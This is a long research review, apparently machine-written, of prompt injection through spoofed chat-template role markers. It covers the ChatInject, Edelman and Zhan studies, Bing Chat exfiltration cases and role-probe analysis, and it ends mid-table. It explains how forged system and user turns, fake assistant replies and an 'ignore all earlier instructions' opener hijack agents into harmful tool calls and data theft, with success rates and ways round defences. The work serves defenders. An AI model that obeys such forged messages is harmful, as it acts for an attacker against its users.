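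An attacker could use this to get around a partial defence. Suppose an application encodes user messages and tool results safely but trusts assistant messages, since the model wrote them. A web page contains a spoofed role marker, and the user asks for a summary that quotes the page. The marker first reaches the model as ordinary tokens. The model copies it into the summary, which the application saves as an assistant message, and on the next turn the marker is encoded as a reserved id. The same could happen with notes an agent saves for later or a report it passes to another agent.

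An application should therefore encode the model's own words as untrusted text. This is harder than for an email, because a reply can also contain genuine reserved ids, such as those around a tool call. Once the reply is plain text, genuine markers look identical to quoted ones.

The application can avoid the problem by saving the token ids that the model generated, but these are useful only with the same tokenizer. It can instead store each tool call in a separate field and let the template write the markers again on the next turn, while the words of the reply go through the safe encoder. This second method also works if the conversation moves to a different model.

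### Hosted services

Customers of a hosted service send and receive text, so they normally cannot see how the provider encodes a marker. OpenAI's tokenizer library and its Harmony renderer are public, for example, but the code the company runs on its own servers may differ. Zhan and colleagues studied only models they could run themselves and left out services that reject marker text.

This uncertainty makes published results harder to compare. On Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues' forged template succeeded in 84.8% of the harmful-tool cases. Chang and colleagues had earlier reported 65.9% in *ChatInject*, testing the same model through a hosted service. The service may have split the markers, but some other difference between the two set-ups must have mattered, because an attack with no markers, only role labels in plain words, also did worse on the hosted service, at 10.7% against 20.4%.

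The server crashes are more direct evidence. Black Hat names Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, NVIDIA NIM, Meta AI and OpenRouter among the affected platforms, so at least one model on each was probably receiving typed placeholders as reserved ids in 2025. The fixes are less informative. A provider could have restored the guarantee for those tokens by encoding the text as ordinary tokens or rejecting it, but it could also have caught the error and left the encoding unchanged. Neither the crashes nor the fixes show how the platforms handle role markers.

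Some services report how many tokens each prompt used, which customers can use to test how a service handles control tokens. Adding Qwen3's start marker to a message should raise the count by one if the service converts the marker to a reserved id, by about six if it splits the marker into ordinary tokens, and not at all if it deletes the marker. The test is not conclusive, because a provider may use different software to count tokens for billing than to prepare the model's input.

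## Recorded cases of spoofed role markers

### Plain-text markers in 2023

On 1 March 2023, the day OpenAI released its programming interface for ChatGPT, Willison (2023) linked to a demonstration of an attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. A web page could make the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing personal information. According to Greshake, the user only had to chat with Bing while the page was open in the browser, without asking about the page.

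Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) printed many of the prompts they used on Bing Chat in *Not what you've signed up for*. Several begin with an imitation system marker, the word "system" in square brackets and a label in parentheses. In one of them, the marker is followed by a fake assistant message in which the chatbot seems to have already accepted orders to hide New York Times articles from the user.

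The researchers put the prompts in local files so no real user would come across them. They did not measure success rates but reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

The token ids of the imitation marker are unknown because Bing Chat's encoding was not visible. The marker consisted of an ordinary word and punctuation, which suggests that it reached the model as ordinary text. If Bing's genuine markers had the same form, the model could not distinguish the imitation from a real one.

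One of the researchers' attacks involved a control token, although not a role marker. Users had noticed that Bing Chat could not repeat the end-of-text marker or finish a sentence that contained it. The researchers wrote a page that told Bing Chat to start every sentence with this marker, and the chatbot often returned a list of links with no text. This could have happened because the model generated the reserved id, which ended its reply, or because Microsoft's software cut the reply wherever the marker's characters appeared.

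In April 2023, a security researcher reported a second Bing Chat attack to Microsoft. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that the malicious text could be as small as a comment or an advertisement on a web page, and that it too opened with imitation system markers. The text took over the conversation at once. After a delay of two turns, Bing Chat wrote a link to an image on the attacker's server, with an encoded summary of the page and the conversation in its address. The browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. In the demonstration, the data included a secret from the researcher's own test page.

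Microsoft told the researcher on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. As far as the researcher could tell, Bing Chat now loaded images only from a few trusted domains. This closed the route the data had left by, but it would not stop a spoofed marker from taking over the conversation. Microsoft may have made other changes not visible from outside. The token ids in this case are also unknown.

In May 2023, Willison based his criticism of delimiters on his own test of an example from a prompting course. ChatGPT had to summarise a passage between two rows of backticks, and the passage contained an instruction to write a poem about pandas. As the course had promised, the model reported the instruction instead of following it. But when Willison typed the delimiter into the passage himself and placed the instruction after it, the model wrote the poem.

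An application could prevent that by deleting delimiters from the input or by choosing random ones that an attacker cannot guess. But Willison's next attack contained no delimiters. He added a made-up summary after the passage, as if the model had already finished its task, and then told it to write the poem, which it again did.

Backticks are ordinary text and don't indicate a role, so neither attack involved a reserved token ID. Like later spoofed conversations, though, the made-up summary makes the real task look finished and the attacker's request look like the next one. Willison showed one successful output for each attack, which proves that the defence can fail but not how often it does.

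In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) got around the safety training of eight models with input that broke or imitated the chat template. This is a form of jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model.

### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much a copied chat template strengthens an indirect prompt injection. They released the paper in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

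In these tests, the attacker controls the text of a tool result but does not know what the user asked for. The baseline attack is in plain text, with an opening line that tells the model to ignore all earlier instructions, followed by a harmful instruction. The template version uses the same words but wraps the opening line in the target model's system markers and the harmful instruction in its user markers, so any difference in success comes from the markers.

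The researchers tested six open and three closed models on InjecAgent and on the workplace chat, travel and banking tasks from AgentDojo. The table gives the attack success rates for the open models in per cent.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, copied template | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, copied template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
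| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.13 | 45.90 | 5.18 | 32.05 |

The two averages that other researchers usually quote, 32.05% and 45.90%, therefore cover only six of the nine models. They also hide large differences. In InjecAgent, the plain injection never worked on GLM-4.5, but the same words in the model's own chat template worked in more than half of the cases. A developer who had tested only plain injections would have thought this model was safe.

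Grok-2 gained only 1.2 points on InjecAgent. Its template has a light separator between messages and writes the system role as a plain word with a colon, so a copy of it differs little from plain text. Chang and colleagues suggest that a forged message carries less authority in a template like this. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model, and Grok-2 gained 13.2 points on AgentDojo, not far below Llama 4's 16.2.

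The attack also interfered with the user's own task. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without injection, 50.9% with the plain injection, and 28.3% with the template version. A user might notice the failed task, but by then the agent could already have taken the harmful action.

Some templates also have markers for the model's reasoning and for tool calls. Chang and colleagues added either forged reasoning that agreed with the attacker or a forged tool call. On GLM-4.5, the attack's success rate in InjecAgent rose from 57.3% to 69.3% with the reasoning and to 72.2% with the tool call. On gpt-oss in AgentDojo, both additions lowered the rate slightly. Both use kinds of token that Hugging Face's splitting option often leaves whole.

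An attacker who controls only one tool result can still write a fake conversation into it. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write seven-turn dialogues in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that a harmful action is necessary. With copied role markers around each turn, these dialogues succeeded in 52.33% of InjecAgent cases on average.

Persuasion sometimes mattered more than the markers. On Qwen3 in AgentDojo, a dialogue with plain role names and colons succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 54.8% for the single instruction in copied markers. The dialogue in copied markers succeeded in 80.5%. But on Kimi-K2, that version succeeded in only 13.9%, less than half the rate of the single instruction.

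### What reached the models in ChatInject

It is unknown whether the copied markers reached the models as reserved ids. Chang and colleagues sent text to every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers, and each provider's software determined how that text was encoded. The table may therefore combine rates from models that received genuine control tokens with rates from models that received imitations.

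In the first of two further tests on AgentDojo, the researchers changed a random tenth of the template's characters. A marker with one wrong letter no longer matches the tokenizer's list, so it can reach the model only as ordinary tokens. The damaged templates still did better than plain injections on all three models tested, Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4. This suggests that an approximate marker in ordinary text is often enough, although the random changes will have left some markers intact.

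In the second test, Zhan and colleagues replaced the template's letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Success fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss, exactly the rates for plain text. But as they point out, the look-alikes change the characters as well as the token ids, so the loss of the reserved ids may not be the reason for the drop.

The makers of the closed models GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not publish their templates, so Chang and colleagues attacked these models with templates from seven open ones. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, of the plain injection and the most successful template for each model.

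| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, best template | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, best template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 31.7 (Qwen3) | 6.4 | 40.1 (gpt-oss) |
| Grok-3 | 2.3 | 50.9 (Gemma 3) | 8.2 | 37.0 (Grok-2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 27.4 (Qwen3) | 8.2 | 10.3 (Gemma 3) |

On AgentDojo, the best template for each closed model came from an open model by the same company. Five of the seven templates were less successful against Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo than plain text with no template, and four of the seven were less successful against GPT-4o on InjecAgent.

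The researchers explain transfer between models by the similarity of their templates. They used an open model to turn each template's markers into vectors, compared the vectors, and found that templates closer to the target's own tended to work better. When Qwen3 was the target in AgentDojo, the most similar template, Kimi-K2's, succeeded in 47.0% of cases, and the least similar, Grok-2's, succeeded in 19.2%.

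Shared marker text may partly explain why one model's template can work against another model. Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 end messages with the same marker text, so a server that parses markers in tool output would turn the end marker of a Kimi-K2 payload into Qwen3's real control token. Qwen3's start and end markers also match those of OpenAI's ChatML, so if GPT-4o still uses them, Qwen3's template was familiar to it. The success of Gemma 3's template on Grok-3 is harder to explain this way, because Google and xAI are unlikely to use the same markers. Grok-3 probably responded to ordinary text that resembled a boundary.

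### Attacks in which every marker was split

In the attack tests that Edelman and colleagues published in October 2026, every spoofed marker reached the model as ordinary text. The models are closed, so outsiders cannot verify this.

The injected text appears to end the tool result, then adds a fake reply from the model and a fake user message asking for what the attacker wants. It's a more complete version of Willison's made-up summary.

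The first tests used AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which the ChatInject experiments had left out. Some of the injected requests are obviously suspicious, such as one that tells the agent to forward a security code from the user's inbox to a stranger and then delete the message.

Because a model might refuse such a request from anyone, the researchers compared the attack with a control. In the control, the agent first completes the user's task, and the real user then asks for the attacker's task. The control rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. If the injection rate divided by the control rate is near 100%, the agent obeys forged user messages about as often as real ones. The researchers tested each model on more than one hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

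| Model | Real user asks (control) | Forged user asks (injection) | Injection-to-control ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer injected requests than Claude Sonnet 5, but in the control it also refused most of these requests from the real user, and the forgery made no noticeable difference to its behavior. Sonnet 5 obeyed the real user much more often than the forged one, so it had some ability to tell them apart. For the owner of an inbox, the injection rate still matters most, because it measures how often harmful actions occur.

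Opus 5's ratio was 103.6%. Edelman and colleagues attribute the excess over 100% to measurement error, so it does not mean that the model favored the attacker.

Because the ratio compares totals, a model could obey the real user on some tasks and the forged user on others and still score close to 100%. The AgentDojo comparison also has no version of the injection without markers. It shows that the forgery worked as a whole, but not how much of its success came from the markers rather than from its wording or its imitation of a finished task.

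**A test with harmless-looking requests.** To avoid suspicious requests, the researchers built a second set of tests with tasks about bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and the weather. The user's request and the attacker's come from the same pool. A typical task is to read the latest email and either add a meeting to the calendar or save a note, depending on what the email says. Another is to forward an email or flag its sender.

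Each task ends in exactly one correct action, and no two tasks in a setting share the same one, so the agent cannot satisfy both the user's request and an injected one with a single action. It also cannot pass the test by doing nothing. Some tasks, such as paying an invoice into an outside account, would do real damage if an attacker requested them. Without an injection, every model chose the correct action more than 95% of the time.

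When the forged user message was in the first tool result, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 followed the attacker's instructions every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 98.8% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model here but one of the least resistant in AgentDojo, where its ratio was 96.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern. Resistance to a spoofed role marker evidently depends on the task, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence about another. These tasks are short and simple, and the near-perfect success rates may not hold for an agent in the middle of a long job.

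Splitting the markers weakened the attack on most of the open models Zhan and colleagues tested, but these rates show that an attacker can impersonate the user without a reserved token ID.

### Tool output with and without escaping

Both sets of tests arguably gave the attacker too much freedom, because the injected text went into the tool result exactly as written. Real tools often return results in a format such as JSON or YAML, and the software escapes characters that would interfere with the format, such as line breaks. AgentDojo normally converts tool output to YAML in this way, so the ratios above are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo results.

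Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that this attacker was more powerful than usual. They argued that this extra power should not matter, because the model can still find the genuine boundaries from the reserved tokens. They repeated the AgentDojo test on two models with escaping on. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the ratios, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and format | Control | Injection | Injection-to-control ratio |
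|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, YAML | 57.3 | 49.6 | 86.6 [76.7–95.9] |
| GPT-5.4, JSON | 57.5 | 47.5 | 82.6 [74.6–90.4] |
| Claude Opus 5, JSON | 32.7 | 27.3 | 83.6 [75.6–91.8] |

The forged user thus remained more than four-fifths as effective as the real one. All three intervals lie below 100%, so the models did treat the two somewhat differently with escaping. JSON escaping protects the format by changing line breaks and quotation marks, but it usually leaves the angle brackets and vertical bars of a role marker unchanged.

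The missing combination is Claude Opus 5 with YAML, where the attack failed. The objection is therefore partly right, since the default format protected one of the two models. It is unclear why, because the same format did not protect GPT-5.4. The other four models were not tested with escaping, and their ratios could fall by more.

The researchers also found a fault in AgentDojo's default test program that let an injection succeed before the agent had done anything, in more than 60% of the benchmark's task pairs. They excluded these attacks from their own figures. In other studies that use the default program, some successes could come from this fault rather than from the model's failure to recognise a forged message.

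The protection from YAML is fragile. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 could resist the attack in testing, then become vulnerable when a programmer switches its tool output from YAML to JSON, which few people would consider a security decision.

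## What the reserved token adds to a forged turn

Spoofed role markers worked on frontier models even when they arrived as ordinary tokens. Preventing the server from converting those markers into reserved ids therefore removes only the extra strength that the conversion would give the forgery. The main ChatInject comparison could not measure that extra strength because it compared copied markers with no markers, which changes the text as well as the ids.

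Zhan and colleagues ran open models on their own servers and sent them token ids directly, so they could give a model the same forged message in either encoding.

### Four versions of one attack

The main experiment uses 400 direct-harm cases and 400 data-stealing cases drawn from InjecAgent. In direct-harm cases, the injected instruction tells the agent to call a harmful tool, and in data-stealing cases it tells the agent to send the user's data to the attacker.

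In every case, the attacker's text appears to end the tool response, opens a system message containing the instruction, and then reopens a user message. The attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool in its next output. In at least 97.5% of successes, the model called no other tool.

Each case has four versions.

| Version | Forged markers | Rest of the tool response |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | One reserved id each | Normal encoding |
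| Split | Several ordinary tokens each | Normal encoding |
| Matched | One reserved id each | Some ordinary words broken into extra tokens |
| Plaintext | None, only role labels in plain words | Normal encoding |

Reserved, Split and Matched all decode to the same text. A server produces Reserved when it parses markers in tool output, and Split when it treats the markers as text.

Comparing Reserved directly with Split would mix two changes. Splitting the markers removes the reserved ids but also lengthens the prompt, by 7 or 8 tokens on GLM-4.5 and by 31 to 33 on Llama-3.1. A model may respond differently to a different token sequence even when the text is the same.

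Matched controls for the extra length. It keeps the reserved ids and breaks up words, beginning at the start of the tool response, until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as Split. The researchers then calculate what they call the identity gap:

identity gap = success rate under Matched − success rate under Split

Matched splits words in ways the tokenizer never would. If this confuses the model, it lowers the success rate under Matched and shrinks the gap, so any error from the control should understate the value of the reserved ids.

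On Llama-3.1-8B's direct-harm cases, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time under Reserved, 97.8% under Matched (about 391 of 400 cases) and 39.7% under Split (about 159 of 400). The extra tokens lowered the success rate by less than half a point, while losing the reserved ids lowered it by about 58 points. The attack succeeded 51.6% of the time under Plaintext, so an attacker whose markers were going to be split would have done better to leave them out.

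The results for all four model families are below. Rates are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
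| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

The reserved ids added 39 to 66 points on three of the four families. The researchers ran every test three to five times and counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run. Every gap except the 0.5-point one met this standard.

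They also checked whether the damage came from disturbing the text right beside the marker. When they put the extra tokens just after the marker, Llama-3.1's direct-harm gap fell from 58 to 44 points, so position explains part of the effect on that model. The same placement made almost no difference on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo, where the agent has to carry out a whole task. They averaged 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks. But the attack also succeeded less often to begin with, so a smaller gap could still be a large relative drop. On Llama-3.1's banking tasks, success fell from 19.1% under Matched to 6.7% under Split, a drop of 12.4 points, or almost two-thirds.

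### Why Qwen3-8B still obeys split markers

Qwen3-8B followed the forged message about three-quarters of the time without any reserved id. The marker's spelling seems to be the reason. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker reduced success on direct-harm cases by 39.1 points, although the marker's length and token count stayed the same. The same change moved success by less than 10 points on every other model, including Qwen3-32B.

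Closer copies also worked better on Qwen3-8B. Attack success rose from 20.4% with plain role labels to 39.6% with a look-alike marker and 74.7% with the exact marker in ordinary tokens. On Llama-3.1, success fell across the same three conditions, from 52.0% to 46.1% to 40.2%, and the reason is unclear.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts, but an option in its chat template turns this off. Without the reasoning, success under Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the versions with reserved ids did slightly better than before, so the identity gap widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. In a repeat of the test, the model called no tool in 64% of Split cases without reasoning, up from 25% with it.

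The same thing happened to a lesser degree on Qwen3-32B, where the gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap barely changed, because the split attack rarely worked even with reasoning on. In relative terms, though, turning reasoning off eliminated at least 60% of successes for the versions without reserved ids and at most 16% for the versions with them.

Zhan and colleagues propose that a reserved id acts as a learned signal that a new message has begun, so the model can act on the instruction straight away. Without it, the model has to infer this from the text, often by reasoning about it. The results fit this explanation, but the test shows only that the split attack depends on reasoning, not what the model concludes while it reasons.

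### The dispute with Deng and colleagues

Seven months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had concluded nearly the opposite, that the attack depends on text that looks like tags, not on particular special tokens. They too split the role markers on Qwen3-8B, in their case into single characters, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the markers' angle brackets with HTML codes reduced it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets reduced it to 0.05%.

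Zhan and colleagues sampled only cases in which their own attack succeeded and a plain-language injection failed. They consider the measure a more serious problem than this selection, because a probability so close to 100% leaves no room for an effect to show.

To test this, they applied a similar measure to their own cases. They ended the prompt with the opening of a tool call and recorded the probability that, among the available tools, the model would name the attacker's next. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into characters lowered the probability from 99.998% to 99.860%, almost as small a change as in the earlier study. On Llama-3.1, splitting them lowered it from 95.52% to 55.72%.

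But when Qwen3-8B generated its output freely, the same character-by-character split cut the attack's success by 54 points. The two measures can differ this much because the first one starts the tool call for the model, so it tests only which tool the model would choose and misses every case where the model would not have called one.

Selecting cases the way Deng and colleagues did raised Qwen3-8B's identity gap on direct-harm cases from 8.1 to 12.8 points, so case selection does not explain the disagreement either.

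The reply convincingly explains why the earlier study found nothing, but it is not an exact replication. Deng and colleagues used a template found by automated search, which Zhan and colleagues did not run. They also describe their measure both as the probability of the target tool call and as the probability of a tool-call token, which could mean just the marker that opens the call.

Both groups found that the marker's appearance matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B, so they disagree less about that model than it seems. The mistake was to generalize this finding to the attack as a whole, since on the other three families most of the attack's strength comes from the reserved ids.

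The effect of splitting markers into single characters varies by model, so an operator would have to test it on each one. On Qwen3-8B, it weakened the attack by 46.6 points more than the tokenizer's normal split did, but on Llama-3.1 the attack was 11.4 points stronger than with the normal split.

### Replacing the vector behind the marker

A model computes only with the vectors that token ids map to, so the effect of a reserved id must come from its vector. Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing the vectors at the marker positions while keeping the token sequence unchanged. A user cannot do this by sending text, but it keeps length and position the same across versions.

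They tried three replacements on all 510 direct-harm cases. The first was the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell the marker. The second was the vector of the ordinary token closest to the marker's own, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The third was the vector of another reserved control token, which marks the end of a text on Qwen3-8B and a call to a built-in tool on Llama-3.1. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

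| Vector at each marker position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| Average of its ordinary tokens | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| Nearest ordinary token | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| Another reserved token | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| For comparison: Split | 78.2 | 39.8 |

On Llama-3.1, the nearest ordinary vector restored the attack completely. The other reserved vector restored it completely or very nearly, even though it replaced both opening and closing markers and does not normally begin a message. The model apparently responds to a fairly general boundary signal and can identify the role from the plain word beside it. The average vector recovered only about a third of what splitting had removed, so having a single token in the marker's place is not enough.

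The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. Its results lie within ten points of each other because splitting weakens the attack so little on that model. Neither ordinary vector did better than Split, but even the nearest single token was not close to the reserved one, with a cosine similarity of just 0.070.

These results show that an ordinary id can have the same effect on a model as a reserved one, and anyone who can write text can produce ordinary ids. The encoding guarantee still holds, because it is only about ids.

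### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests. If reserved markers are effective because they appear at genuine message boundaries during this training, they should have no advantage in the base model.

The researchers compared three base models with their tuned versions. Because they could not score the base models' replies, they again added the opening of a tool call to the prompt, this time to compare the model's logits for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and they have no upper limit that could hide an effect. The gap below is the attacker's lead under Matched minus its lead under Split.

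| Model | Gap in base version (logits) | Gap in tuned version (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

Tuning moved all three models towards the reserved marker, while their response to the extra tokens did not change significantly. The two larger base models favoured the split version. The direction of the shift is better supported than its size, because the size varies widely between models and the test used Qwen's tool-call format for Seed-OSS, which has its own format.

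Training a model to respect its role markers also makes a genuine reserved id more useful to an attacker who manages to insert one.

### Why split markers still work on frontier models

Edelman and colleagues fooled closed frontier models with split markers. They mention that Zhan and colleagues found a smaller effect, but say that modern models are still vulnerable "when implemented correctly". The two studies differ in several ways.

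| | Zhan and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages | A system message with the instruction, then an opened user message | A model reply, a user request, then a tool call and its result |
| Models | Open models from four families | Closed models from three companies |
| Requests | Mostly calls to harmful tools or theft of data | AgentDojo tasks, and many harmless-looking requests |
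| Reserved ids in the forgery | Present in some versions | Never present |
| Main measure | Difference between two encodings | Success, in AgentDojo relative to a real user's request |

The results are compatible. Zhan and colleagues measured how much the reserved ids add to a forged turn, while Edelman and colleagues measured how much an attacker can do without them. Both numbers can be large for the same model if the rest of the forgery is persuasive.

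The forged messages themselves matter. Zhan and colleagues also tried a version closer to Edelman and colleagues', with a fake reply from the model followed by a user message containing the instruction. On Qwen3-8B, this succeeded in 94.7% of cases with split markers and 94.1% with reserved ones, so the reserved ids added nothing. But on Llama-3.1, it succeeded in 45.4% of cases with split markers and in all cases with reserved ones.

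A forged user message also worked better on GLM-4.5 than a forged system message. Changing only the role name in the original forgery raised success with split markers from 11.4% to 35.8%. A better forgery can therefore make up for the missing ids on some models but not on others.

Edelman and colleagues add a fake tool result to the end of their version, so the genuine marker that closes the real result fits the forged conversation. Neither group compared forgeries with and without this ending, and nobody has reported results for the full version on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS.

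Differences between the models probably matter too. Frontier models may resemble Qwen3-8B, which can infer a message boundary from text when it is allowed to reason. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that role tags, imitated style and plain statements of authorship all affected the same internal representation of role in four models, which supports the idea that other cues can stand in for a marker. But reasoning alone cannot be the explanation, because GLM-4.5 also reasons and still resisted most of the split forgeries.

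The choice of task can hide or exaggerate the effect. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, Zhan and colleagues' forgery succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases on Qwen3-32B even with reserved ids, and the identity gap was only 0.5 points. Edelman and colleagues succeeded far more often on tasks from the same group without reserved ids, but they used different messages, different models and unescaped tool output. No experiment has separated the effects of these three differences.

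The identity gap of the frontier models is also unknown. In the tests with harmless-looking requests, three of them followed the split forgery every time, so reserved ids could not have raised the rate. Zhan and colleagues identified the same problem in Deng and colleagues' study. A useful test would need tasks on which the split forgery often fails, and a way to put real reserved ids inside a tool result. With a closed model, normally only the developer can insert those ids.

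### What split encoding buys a defender

For an operator, the identity gap overstates the benefit of splitting markers, because an attacker can switch to another method when the markers no longer work well. On Llama-3.1, splitting cut the copied template's success rate from about 98% to 40%, but an attacker could still reach 52% with plain role labels. A fairer measure compares the success of the attacker's best option with and without the defence.

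Zhan and colleagues made this comparison for two kinds of attacker. The first could use six simple respellings fixed in advance. The second could try between 115 and 133 alternatives to the markers, none of which contained a reserved id. The researchers picked the most successful alternative on one set of cases and measured it on another. The table gives direct-harm success rates in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Split encoding, fixed respellings | Split encoding, search |
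|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

Split encoding removed 45 to 52 points against the first attacker on three of the models, and 1.6 to 12.2 points against the second on all four. The best alternative on every model except Qwen3-8B used ordinary tokens with vectors similar to those of the reserved tokens, as the vector replacements on Llama-3.1 would suggest.

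Finding such tokens requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for these four models. But keeping the weights secret may not prevent a search. Deng and colleagues searched for templates using only a model's replies. Their attack on the closed model Qwen-Flash succeeded 55.84% of the time without a filter and 50.00% of the time when a filter removed tags from tool output. This is only indirect evidence, because a tag filter differs from split encoding.

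Splitting the markers still takes little effort and is worth doing, provided the encoder also splits tool-protocol tokens. It prevents the easiest form of the attack, copying the model's published template, from having the full effect of a real message boundary. It also keeps forged and genuine messages distinguishable in the token sequence, which is necessary for training a model to tell them apart.

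But an operator should not rely on this defence when deciding whether to give an agent access to payments or private files, because an attacker who can practise on a downloaded copy of the same model may see their success rate fall by only a few percentage points.

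## How language models infer who is speaking

Frontier models treated forged user messages as real even when the messages contained no reserved ids, so they must have inferred who was speaking partly from other evidence. In a normal conversation, a user's request follows a genuine user marker, sounds like a person asking for something, and comes after the system message. A model could rely on any mixture of these cues and still attribute nearly every message correctly. Its mistakes would appear only when the cues disagree, as they do when an attacker writes an email for an agent to read.

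| Cue | Example | Can the author of an email control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved marker | The control token that opens a tool message | Only if the encoding guarantee fails |
| Text that looks like a marker | A copied user header | Yes |
| Style and meaning | A short request, or a passage that resembles a model's reasoning | Yes |
| Position | Text at the start of the sequence, which usually comes from the developer | Only within the email |
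| Claim of authorship | A sentence attributing the next paragraph to the user | Yes |

A change of language can help a model keep messages apart. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on conflicting instructions written in the same language and in different languages. Twelve of 13 models followed the higher-priority instruction more often when the languages differed, with a mean gain of 3.0 percentage points.

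### Role probes

A model's behaviour alone cannot show which cue it used, or even whether it misattributed the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tried to measure attribution directly by examining activations, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer.

Their instrument, the role probe, is a simple classifier that takes the activation of one token and returns a probability for each role. They used five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. For an activation h, the probability of role r is

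P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where w_r is a learned vector, b_r is a learned number, and the sum runs over all the roles. Training the probe does not change the model. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought.

To train the probe, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the markers of each role in turn. A paragraph about a bridge, for example, would appear once as a system message, once as a user message, and so on. Because the words stay the same, the probe can learn only how the markers change the activations of the text between them. It never receives the activations of the markers themselves. A probe trained on real conversations would be hard to interpret, because user messages have user markers and also sound like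 users, and the probe could learn either.

Position could still have revealed the role, since a model's answer comes after its reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block before each answer and matching filler before the passages in other roles. They accepted a probe only if it worked on both unseen web text and real conversations, which its training data did not include.

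### Style against genuine markers

The researchers first tested a short conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, advised a beginner on growing tomatoes. They ran the conversation through the model with its correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside a single user message. The table shows how strongly, as an average percentage, the probe assigned each kind of text to its original role.

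| Markers | Reasoning text scored as reasoning | User text scored as user | Assistant text scored as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
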